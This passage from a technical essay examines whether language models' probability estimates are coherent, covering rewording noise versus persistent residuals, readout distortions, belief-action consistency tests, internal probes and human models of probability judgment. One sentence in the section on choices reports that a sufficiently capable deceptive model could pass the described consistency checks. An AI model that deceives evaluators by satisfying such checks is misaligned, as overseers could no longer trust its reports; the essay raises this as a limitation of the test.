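where μᵢ is the item's true residual and eᵢₖ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Writing r̄ᵢ for the average of an item's three residuals, Potash estimates four quantities:

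- **Rewording noise:** σ, the square root of the variance among an item's three residuals, averaged over items
- **Persistent residual:** √(average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3)
- **Direction:** the average of r̄ᵢ over all items, with its sign
- **Spread:** √(variance of r̄ᵢ between items − σ²/3)

The term σ²/3 is the noise variance that remains after averaging three residuals. If subtracting it leaves a negative number under the square root, the estimate is zero.

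Two invented items show the calculation. The first has residuals of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Their average is 0 and their variance is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13, so the noise is √0.13, or about 0.36. The persistent part is the square root of 0 − 0.13/3, but that difference is negative, so the estimate is set to zero.

The second item has residuals of +0.35, +0.30 and +0.25. Their average is 0.30 and their variance is 0.0025, so the noise is 0.05 and the persistent part is √(0.09 − 0.0025/3), or about 0.30. The two items have similar average absolute residuals, 0.27 and 0.30. A tester who used only the first wording would think the first item was more incoherent.

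Three answers are too few to judge a single item. With noise of 0.36, the average of three residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the first item could easily have a true residual of 0.2. Potash therefore pools the calculation over all items.

The square of the persistent residual is the sum of the squares of the direction and the spread. If a model's true residual is +0.3 on every item, the direction is 0.3 and the spread is zero. If a second model's true residual is +0.3 on half of the items and −0.3 on the other half, the direction is zero and the spread is 0.3. The persistent residual is 0.3 in both cases, but a fixed correction would remove only the first model's incoherence.

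### Results for seven models

Potash tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI, Google and Z.ai. The mean residual in the table is the average absolute residual over 90 items in the first wording. The noise, spread, direction and persistent residual come from 57 items, which give 83 instances because some items test the identity in two ways. All are in log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

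| Model | Mean residual | Noise | Persistent residual | Direction | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.11) | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.21) | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 | 0.20 |
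| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.34) | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.33) | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.49) | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 | 0.32 |

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual of 0.26 and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is 0.28 and GLM's is 0.11. Most of GLM's incoherence is therefore instability, which averaging can reduce. If noise is independent between wordings, averaging ten wordings would, by these estimates, reduce GLM's root-mean-square residual from 0.54 to 0.20. Gemini's would fall only from 0.57 to 0.32, and no number of wordings would bring it below 0.28.

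The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the two estimates suggest. Gemini's interval excludes zero and GLM's doesn't, but the intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25. Potash warns that the estimate tends to be too high when the true value is near zero, and so counts persistent incoherence as detected only when the interval excludes zero. Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT meet this standard. Opus's estimate is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14, so it may be no more coherent than GPT. GPT's lower noise makes a small persistent residual easier to detect.

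With only 83 instances, the intervals are wide, and they may still be too narrow. Potash calculated them by resampling instances as if they were independent, but instances from the same item share a direct answer.

DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent residual is based on squares, so a few large errors raise it more than they raise the mean. For example, if nine items had a residual of 0 and a tenth had 0.85, the mean would be 0.085 and the root mean square would be 0.27.

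Most of the persistent incoherence was specific to particular items. In every model except GLM, the average lean across items accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual. Correcting Gemini's average lean of −0.11 would reduce its persistent residual only from 0.28 to 0.26. The direction of the lean also varies by model, with Haiku's direct answers tending to be too high relative to the parts and Gemini's too low.

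The models were nearly coherent on plain calculations. No model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on the pump and news-source items that stated every number. The largest residuals came from claims made up of linked statements with evidence described in words, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. Verbal evidence alone doesn't explain this, because the same two models averaged only 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal pump items. All seven models gave the causes probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1, so a tester who ran only this partition check would have missed the problem. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, which tests the same law by dividing populations into ever smaller groups, also found widespread violations in frontier models.

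Longer reasoning did not predict greater coherence. The most coherent models, GPT and Opus, used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The correlations between reasoning length and the size of the residual ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and every interval included zero.

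Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hot Mess of AI* that models become more "incoherent" as they reason for longer, but their "error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. A model that gives the same contradictory probabilities every time would score zero on this measure, so their result doesn't conflict with Potash's.

### Larger residuals, larger errors

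Potash found that within every model, answers with larger residuals were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Gemini's direct answers were off by an average of 1.68 log-odds when the residual was above 0.5, and by 0.41 when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this relationship is arithmetically forced. The direct answer and the answer implied by the parts both estimate the same true probability, so the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their errors:

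|residual| ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer.

In the breakdown example, the residual is 0.38, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong by 0.19 or more, whatever the truth is. The direct answer could be exactly right, with all the error in the parts, so the residual's correlation with the direct answer's error is partly an empirical finding about these models.

We can therefore treat a large residual as a warning without knowing the outcome, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's 25 cases and only 28% of Haiku's 32 cases.

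### What repeated questions cannot remove

Repeated runs don't reveal an error that occurs in all of them. A system that gives Report A on every run has no noise and no residual, but it is still biased. Averaging also does little for a system whose answers rarely change. When Andrews and Sarkar tried averaging with GPT-OSS-120B, it improved the model's coherence only modestly.

Such repeated errors are common in factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that Qwen and Llama models got wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that were the same in every sample. Asking a different model may reveal more of these repeated errors than asking the same model again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B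 had made one.

Rewording a prompt reveals some errors that repeating it exactly does not. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that when models had to choose the 20 most relevant genes from a fixed table, each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs, but small changes in wording sometimes led to a very different list.

But rewording a prompt may change the question. The two gene prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been a reasonable response. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a clearer example from a question about two terms that describe weather. A paraphrase turned the answer "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", which is no longer a pair of terms. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*,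 treats rewordings as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing and keep the task, content and answer format constant.

Potash's three wordings are close enough in meaning to satisfy that condition. However, each model answered each wording only once, so the noise estimate combines the effect of wording with the variation between answers to the same wording. Messing's analysis separates the two, which requires several answers to each wording. This matters because repeating one prompt reduces only the second kind of variation.

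The method also assumes that noise averages to zero, but *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random noise can push human probability judgments in a consistent direction.

Finally, a residual can persist because a model answers a different question from the intended one. One of Potash's items asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, regardless of its production line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the proportion among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of them from the better line. Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied the right figure, 0.605. The main test carries a similar risk because every conditional question asked the model to suppose that it had learned a fact "from a completely reliable check". A model that consistently misread this phrase would have a persistent residual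 in all three wordings.

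## Does the fault lie in the system's estimates or in how they are read out?

If a system's answers fail a coherence check, then the system's estimates are incoherent, the readout does not report them faithfully, or both. Matta and colleagues stress this about their own tests. A residual that persists over many repetitions does not rule out a faulty readout, because a readout can be wrong in the same way every time.

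It is also unclear how closely a language model's answers reflect any estimate inside it. As *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out, a model can answer a question about its beliefs without reporting an internal state, because it only has to produce a reasonable answer that fits its training.

### How a readout can distort coherent estimates

Suppose the machine has exactly one fault and a model's estimates match the true chances: 0.5 for the bearing, 0.3 for the filter and 0.2 for the wire. Any of the three common readouts could still make these estimates look incoherent.

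A stated probability depends on how the model has learned to write about probability. If training has taught it to sound sure, it may write 0.9 whenever someone asks how likely a particular diagnosis is to be right. Its stated probabilities for three diagnoses would then total 2.7.

Researchers usually obtain a token probability by looking only at the tokens for the permitted answers and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. This can discard most of the model's prediction. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) measured how much probability the permitted answers had before rescaling. The average was 66% in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model trained as an assistant, but 1% in the version without that training. If "yes" has a probability of 0.006 and "no" has 0.004, the readout gives 0.6 for "yes", although 99% of the probability is on other text.

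When a model answers the same question many times, the share of each answer depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in effect squares the probability of each one-word answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. If someone asks which fault is present, the probabilities of 0.5 for a worn bearing and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two faults become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. If someone asks whether the bearing is worn, "yes" and "no" both start at 0.5 and stay there. A worn bearing therefore gets a share of 0.658 in one question and 0.5 in the other, even though the underlying estimates agree.

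### Three readouts of one model

Matta and colleagues applied all three readouts to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, sampling 16 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They got the stated number by asking the model after each answer how likely that answer was to be correct. They got the token probability by asking the model whether the answer was true or false and comparing the probabilities of those two words. They got the answer share by having the model group the 16 answers by meaning and taking the fraction in each group.

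The tests fall into three groups. Structural tests check whether the confidence follows the rules of probability. Faithfulness tests check whether the confidence stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Usefulness tests compare the confidence with the correct answers to measure calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

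Two of the structural tests use two-step questions, such as "Where was the author of this novel born?" The confidence in the full answer should equal the confidence in the author multiplied by the confidence in the birthplace given the author. It should also be no higher than the confidence in the birthplace when the question names the author.

| Test | Perfect result | Stated number | Answer share |
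|---|---|---|---|
| Partition: average gap between the total and 1 | 0 | 5.055 | 0 |
| Product rule: average gap | 0 | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Implication: share of questions violating it | 0% | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average change between paraphrases | 0 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 1 | 0.559 | 0.825 |

The stated numbers look more coherent on three of the four tests that need no correct answers, but they barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is because nearly all of them are close to 1. They satisfy the product rule because 1 = 1 × 1, they satisfy the implication because 1 is no greater than 1, and they hardly change when someone rewords the question.

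The partition test exposes saturation. On hard factual questions, the 16 samples often contain several different answers, of which at most one can be correct. The stated numbers' average gap of 5.055 is about what six different answers would produce if the model rated each one as certain. Answer shares always pass this test because they are fractions of the same 16 samples and so add up to 1. Token probabilities had an average gap of 4.132 on the partition test, close to that of the stated numbers, but their gap of 0.268 on the product rule was close to that of the answer shares.

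Matta and colleagues conclude that the answer shares reveal real incoherence in the model. The 31.0% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, partly because a share of 16 samples is a rough estimate. If a model would repeat its main answer 70% of the time on a two-step question and 80% of the time on the easier second step, those rates would be coherent, but random sampling would still reverse their order in about one comparison out of five. Matta and colleagues argue against noise because going from 4 to 16 samples widened the differences between equivalent wordings, but that result concerns rewording, not the implication.

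They also propose attributing a structural failure to the model only if the readout passes the faithfulness tests. Answer shares don't clearly pass, since they changed by 0.163 between paraphrases. Sampling noise could explain much of that change, because two shares, each computed from 16 samples, differ by about 0.14 on average when the true share is 0.5 for both.

The logical relation can fail too. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith wrote the novel, and it knows where Smith was born. The tester then reveals that the author was Jones, whose birthplace the model doesn't know, and its confidence about the author's birthplace drops to 30%. The test counts this as a violation, but a coherent person could respond the same way, because the name Jones is new information that contradicts what they believed. Testers could avoid most of these cases by using only questions where the model already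 gets the first step right.

Five other models had implication violation rates of 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced its average product-rule gap from 0.244 to 0.144 but barely changed its sensitivity to wording.

### Two interfaces and an exact answer

Chen and Li avoid the question of what a model "really" believes by asking about events whose exact probabilities can be calculated from the prompt. They generated 1,000 small worlds, each containing four types of item. The prompt gives the number of items of each type and, in many worlds, some evidence about an item drawn at random. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the item is of each type.

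In one world the four types have counts of 67, 85, 9 and 79, and a sensor produces the observed reading with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which add up to 158.5. The probability that the item is one of the first two types is therefore (33.5 + 76.5)/158.5, or about 0.694.

TypeSafe's Jev has separate interfaces for yes/no questions and for choices among options. It gave this event a probability of 0.84 through the yes/no interface and 0.97 when the event was presented as a choice between two options. Chen and Li assume a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for deferring to someone else, so answering is worthwhile only at a probability of at least 0.9. The system therefore defers at 0.84, with a loss of 0.10, but answers "yes" at 0.97, with an expected loss of 0.306.

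They chose this world as an illustration, but the two interfaces led to different actions in 32.8% of all worlds. Noise explains little of this, because Jev's probabilities differed by 0.194 on average between the interfaces and by only 0.019 between identical requests.

The comparison also covers Kev, an open model that assigns probabilities to the options it receives, and the token probabilities of the two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The error in the table is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between a model's probabilities and the exact ones.

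| Model | Error | Complement residual | Gap between question forms | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.235 | 0.506 | 0.063 | 14.9% |
| Jev | 0.268 | 0.093 | 0.194 | 32.8% |
| Qwen, assistant | 0.320 | 0.800 | 0.113 | 34.2% |
| Qwen, base | 0.374 | 0.116 | 0.214 | 0% |

Kev has the smallest error, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to a total about 0.5 away from 1. The base version of Qwen has the largest error but one of the smallest complement residuals (the distance of that total from 1). The two coherence measures also rank the models differently. The base version never changed its action, but only because it always deferred, so a tester who looked only at decisions would miss the large gap between its answers.

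Changing the readout of a single model had an even larger effect on decisions. When Chen and Li had the assistant version of Qwen write out its probabilities, the numbers differed from its token probabilities by 0.17 on average, and the action changed in 58% of cases.

Readouts can agree and still be inaccurate. The gap of 0.13 in the example implies an average error of at least half that, 0.065, but the actual average error was 0.211 because both answers were too high. Over all worlds, this minimum accounted for 52% of Jev's average error on these pairs and only 11% of Kev's. Averaging two readouts doesn't always help either. When deferring incurred a loss of 0.10, averaging Jev's two answers gave an average loss of 0.0989, slightly more than the 0.0965 from using the yes/no interface alone.

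These are small artificial worlds, and three of the four systems are small models, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to larger ones.

### Do choices match the stated probabilities?

A system's choices also provide evidence about its estimates, but they depend on its preferences too. A doctor who treats a patient with a 20% chance of having a disease may do so because they consider a missed diagnosis much worse than an unnecessary treatment. Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, so a test requires some standard for how they should fit together.

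*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that don't require knowing the system's preferences. The only assumptions are that the system tends to choose actions with higher expected value, and that this value depends on the action and the true state of the world.

One condition is that the stated probability should reflect all the information that affects the system's choice. Suppose a diagnostic system gives each of 100 machines a 0.5 probability of having a worn bearing. It replaces the bearing in 50 of them, and 35 of those bearings turn out to be worn. Of the 50 bearings it leaves in place, only 15 are worn. The system replaced more worn bearings than sound ones even though its stated probabilities were all the same, so it must have used information that those probabilities left out.

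The other condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the system's choices should move only towards actions that are more valuable when the event is true. For example, the system shouldn't replace the bearing more often at 0.3 than at 0.7.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They used 200 cases per task and repeated each question five times. They asked each model for the probability of the condition in one session, and in a separate session asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

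All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition, but mostly by a small amount. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. The second condition had more support. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

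A violation of the first condition suggests that the fault lies in the readout, because the model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities lack. The cause may be harmless, since a model that rounds 0.47 and 0.53 to 0.5 but acts on the unrounded values would also violate the condition. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that the stated probability is the model's belief, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could meet them. Testing the first condition also requires known outcomes.

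A check of the law of total probability on the same tasks showed that models whose choices matched their stated probabilities were not necessarily coherent. A stated probability can therefore describe a model's choices well and still contradict the model's other answers.

Older models did worse in a betting test. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then had them bet at the market's odds. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not. This held for both stated numbers and token probabilities. The bets were fairly stable, with a correlation of 85 to 90% between their directions under two different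 goals. The models saw the market's probability only when betting, and seeing it could have changed their estimates. But a model that moved its estimate only part of the way towards the market's would still bet on the same side.

### Reading estimates from inside the model

Researchers can also try to bypass the model's answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to estimate how likely a statement was to be true, false or neither. The "neither" category was for statements about invented things. They studied 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions.

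The coherence test probed two statements and a conditional that combined them, such as "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Paris is in France." In the three-valued logic it used, a conditional is true only if its second part is true, so the probability that the conditional is true can't exceed the probability that its second part is true. The test also included three similar inequalities.

At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four inequalities exactly, a test that a pair fails with a violation of any size. But most pairs were close to coherent. The typical change needed to reach the nearest coherent set was 1.5 percentage points per number for city locations, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for word definitions.

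A probe is itself a readout and can introduce its own faults. Dies and colleagues found larger departures from coherence when they used another type of probe. A probe can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Dies and colleagues trained their probe for conditionals on labels that follow the same three-valued logic as the test, so some of the measured coherence may come from the probe's training. Yamin and colleagues raise the more general concern that labelled training data add outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief.

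### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the readout makes incoherence unavoidable even if the model's internal estimates are coherent. A language model answers "How likely is A?" by predicting which number is most likely to follow the question, and Goldstein argues that this is a different task from estimating how likely A is.

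Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views of the world, each of them coherent.

| View | Model's probability for the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answer is "30%" for A, with a probability of 0.4, and "40%" for B. But views 2 and 3 both give "30%" for "A or B", so that answer has a probability of 0.6. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it outputs 30%, 40% and 30%, although the last number should be 70%. A bettor can then sell the model contracts that pay $100 on A and on B for $30 and $40, buy one on "A or B" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happens.

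Picking answers at random according to their probabilities doesn't help, because each answer might come from a different view. Averaging the three views would give coherent estimates of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

The argument assumes that the model's token probabilities track the meaning of the text, so that its probability of writing "30%" after a question about A equals its probability for the view that A is 30% likely. It also assumes that the model remains uncertain between several such views. A model that puts nearly all its probability on writing "21%" violates the first assumption and avoids the problem. Goldstein replies that such token probabilities may predict text less accurately. This matters less for a model whose developers later train it to answer well, and they can also train it directly against exploitable answers. A model that reasons before answering can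 calculate the average explicitly, which leaves little doubt about the number to write.

Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where its context includes its earlier answers, as GPT-OSS-120B nearly was in Andrews and Sarkar's joint test.

Results from separate sessions show that predicting the next word doesn't force a model to make large coherence errors. Goldstein's three answers allow an arbitrage profit of 0.133 per unit staked, but GPT-OSS-120B's answers in separate sessions allowed only 0.002 on average. Potash's most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, also came close to coherence when they answered every question in a separate call. None of these models was exactly coherent, so the results don't refute the claim that models can't be perfectly coherent.

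Goldstein also considers whether a model might have coherent internal estimates that its answers don't express, and replies that these would not be beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a model's output depends only on which text is likely. This matters for whether a model is an agent, but a tester who only wants a reliable estimate can use a coherent internal readout even if it doesn't reflect a belief.

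### Checks that help to locate the fault

The most direct check is to compare two readouts of the same estimates. If stated numbers and token probabilities both violate the same identity on the same questions, in the same direction and by similar amounts, the fault is more likely in the estimates. If only one violates it, the fault is more likely in the readout. Both readouts must be able to fail the test, which rules out partition checks on answer shares, since those shares always sum to one.

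Paraphrasing a question can test a single readout method. If the method's probability for an event changes more between wordings than between repeats of one wording, the same sensitivity to wording could make its probabilities for different events violate the rules of probability.

A system whose answers all lie between 0.98 and 1 can't violate an implication by more than 0.02. This saturation makes it unfair to compare the system's record on implications with that of a system that uses the whole scale. A tester can instead compare the two on questions where they give similar probabilities.

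Dies and colleagues showed that a belief's stability is distinct from its probability by comparing pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. To measure stability, they took the other statements the model didn't reject and calculated the share that, when supposed true, left the belief's probability above a threshold. They then challenged the model's answers three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the evidence from most single combinations was weak. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11.

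Reversing the order of the options can expose a preference for a position or label. Chen and Li tested the assistant version of Qwen, whose probabilities for an event and its opposite had added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.80 on average. They moved "yes" from after "no" to before it and swapped the two answers' codes. The events and evidence stayed the same, so a faithful readout would have given the same probabilities, but the average gap fell to 0.44. Almost half of the apparent incoherence therefore depended on how the question presented its options. Chen and Li changed the order and codes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The remaining 0.44 could come from another fault in the readout or from the model's estimates.

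## Can one systematic distortion make coherent estimates look incoherent?

A system can hold coherent estimates and still give incoherent answers if it distorts every estimate in the same way before reporting it. The incoherence then comes from a bias, and its pattern can reveal the bias before anyone knows an outcome.

The easiest distortion to analyse is a straight line. Suppose the system's underlying estimate for an event is p and its answer is

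r = a + bp,

with the same a and b for every question. The system adds the amount a to every answer, and b stretches the differences between answers if it is above 1 and compresses them if it is below 1. The underlying estimates are coherent but need not be accurate.

### What the distortion does to each identity

For an event and its opposite, the two answers are a + bp and a + b(1 − p), which add up to 2a + b whatever p is. The same substitution works for any identity that only adds and subtracts probabilities.

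| Expression | Coherent value | Value after the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) | 1 | 2a + b |
| Sum over a partition with K outcomes | 1 | Ka + b |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | a |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 2a |
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |

Each added probability contributes one *a* to the total, and each subtracted probability removes one. The last expression adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so the *a* terms cancel and it stays at zero even when all four answers are wrong.

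The average partition total and the average complement total are enough to recover the distortion. The partition total exceeds the complement total by (K − 2)a, so with three outcomes the difference is a. Subtracting 2a from the complement total gives b, and (r − a)/b then gives the underlying estimate for each answer r.

### Three distortions with the same total

Suppose a system's underlying estimates match the true chances, and its only fault is one systematic distortion. Three different distortions would each make the reported estimates add up to 1.15.

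| | Shrinkage | Multiplication by 1.15 | Added 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.15 and 0.7 | 0 and 1.15 | 0.05 and 1 |
| Worn bearing | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| Blocked filter | 0.36 | 0.345 | 0.35 |
| Loose wire | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Total for the three faults | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Total for a fault and its opposite | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

The last column is Report B. A tester who sees only the three fault probabilities can't tell which distortion produced them, but can find out by asking "Is the bearing sound?" as well as "Is the bearing worn?" Shrinkage pulls every answer towards 0.5, so it raises one member of a complementary pair by as much as it lowers the other.

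The distinction affects the remedy. Dividing by 1.15 restores the multiplied answers exactly. Applied to the shrunken answers it gives 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25, which add up to 1 but understate the bearing and overstate the wire. The right correction there is to subtract 0.15 and divide by 0.7. (The multiplied and added versions could also be deliberate margins, which need no correction.)

One complementary pair is rarely enough. If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.04, a pair's total has one of about 0.057, which is more than the gap between 1.10 and 1.15. Averaging over 50 pairs reduces the uncertainty to 0.008.

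Two totals always yield some a and b, which then predict the total for a partition of another size. Comparing that prediction with the actual total tests whether the line fits. With four outcomes, the predicted total is 1.30 under shrinkage, 1.15 under multiplication and 1.20 under addition.

### How random errors produce shrinkage

Psychologists described this pattern in people before anyone tested language models. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts propose that people follow probability theory but read their memories unreliably. A person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability d. Later authors call this model "probability theory plus noise".

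Suppose a mechanic remembers 100 machines, of which 30 had a blocked filter, and misreads 15% of them. On average the mechanic counts 25.5 of the 30 blocked filters correctly and mistakes 10.5 of the other 70 for blocked filters, which makes 36. For the bearing the count is 42.5 + 7.5 = 50, and for the wire it is 17 + 12 = 29. These are the shrunken answers in the table. In general the average answer is

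(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = d + (1 − 2d)p,

so a = d and b = 1 − 2d.

Random miscounting raises the estimate for a rare event on average, because there are many more chances to miscount upwards than downwards. As the mechanic answers repeatedly, the average settles at 0.36, not 0.30. Averaging over repetitions or wordings removes only noise that is centred on the right value.

Costello and Watts tested the model on weather estimates. In the first data set, 83 people had considered 12 pairs of conditions, such as cloudy and cold, and judged on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely a random day in Ireland was to meet each condition, both, or at least one. In 49% of cases a person gave "A and B" a higher probability than A or than B, which is the conjunction fallacy. Yet P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) averaged only 0.66 points.

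The second experiment, with 66 students, added questions such as "cold and not windy". Four expressions that should each equal d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 percentage points, and two that should equal 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7. These averages suggest that d is about 0.25, which would turn the three fault probabilities into 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35.

The model fits less well for the expressions that should be zero. The two in the second experiment averaged −3.9 and +3.8 points. Each average is more than three standard errors from zero if the 594 values behind it are independent, and only their joint average is close to zero. A later version of the model can account for this by adding extra noise, Δd, to "and" and "or" questions. The last expression in the first table then averages 2Δd × (P(A) + P(B) − 1) instead of zero, so it is negative for pairs of unlikely events.

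A person who answered 50 to every question would produce the same main pattern, leaving 0, 50 and 100 points on the three kinds of expression, because the 0 : 1 : 2 ratio holds for any b, including zero. But that person would never commit the conjunction fallacy, whereas the students with a higher estimated d committed it more often (the correlation was 0.57).

### Shrinkage as a sensible hedge

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same straight line from a process without misreading. They suppose that a person recalls or imagines N cases, counts the S cases in which the event happens, and hedges because the sample is small. The hedge adds β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

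estimate = (S + β)/(N + 2β).

The average estimate is β/(N + 2β) + [N/(N + 2β)] × p. With seven real cases and 1.5 imaginary ones on each side, this is 0.15 + 0.7p, the same shrinkage as before.

The hedge makes the answers incoherent on average, but it can make them more accurate. If the underlying probability of a blocked filter is 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.030 for the plain share of seven cases and 0.018 for the hedged estimate. For very rare events, the hedge makes estimates less accurate. At a probability of 0.02, this error is 0.003 for the plain share and 0.022 for the hedged estimate.

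The incoherence comes from pulling every answer towards the same point. Suppose the person adds the same three imaginary machines but gives one to each fault. The average answers become 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24, which add up to 1, and the answer for "not the bearing" becomes 0.55. Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of hedge, called a Dirichlet prior, keeps the average answers coherent. But the person must keep track of how many outcomes each event contains, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that people avoid this because everyday events are rarely so clear-cut.

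The two models make the same average predictions for single events and for "and" and "or" questions. They differ on conditional probabilities, because the noise model treats these as a ratio of two misread counts, while the Bayesian Sampler moves them toward 0.5 like any other probability. For strongly related events, the models therefore make different predictions for four identities that contain conditional probabilities. The noise model predicts an average of zero for all four, while the Bayesian Sampler predicts positive values for rare events and negative values for common ones.

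Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people to estimate how likely English weather was to be "icy" and "frosty", which is rare, or "normal" and "typical", which is common. Seven of the eight identity averages differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. In a second experiment, with 84 other people and weakly related events, the identities couldn't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from the noise model. Comparing the models on the full spread of individual answers gave mixed results, and favoured the noise model in the second experiment when the analysis allowed larger samples. The evidence for shrinkage is therefore stronger than the evidence for either model's explanation of it.

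### The rival prediction of support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained similar errors differently in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a "support", roughly the weight of evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A is the support for A divided by the combined support for A and its alternative.

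The estimates for an event and its opposite then add up to 1 automatically. Estimates for three or more outcomes add up to more than 1, because a vague alternative such as "some other fault" gets less support than the same faults do when named. Suppose the supports for bearing, filter and wire are 5, 3 and 2, and unnamed alternatives count for only 80% of their support. The bearing gets 5/(5 + 4), or 0.56, the filter 0.35 and the wire 0.24, for a total of 1.14.

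In a well-known example, one group of people estimated that 18% of deaths in the United States were due to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Another group estimated 58% for all natural causes together. Under a straight-line distortion, the 15-point difference would equal 2a, so a would be 0.075.

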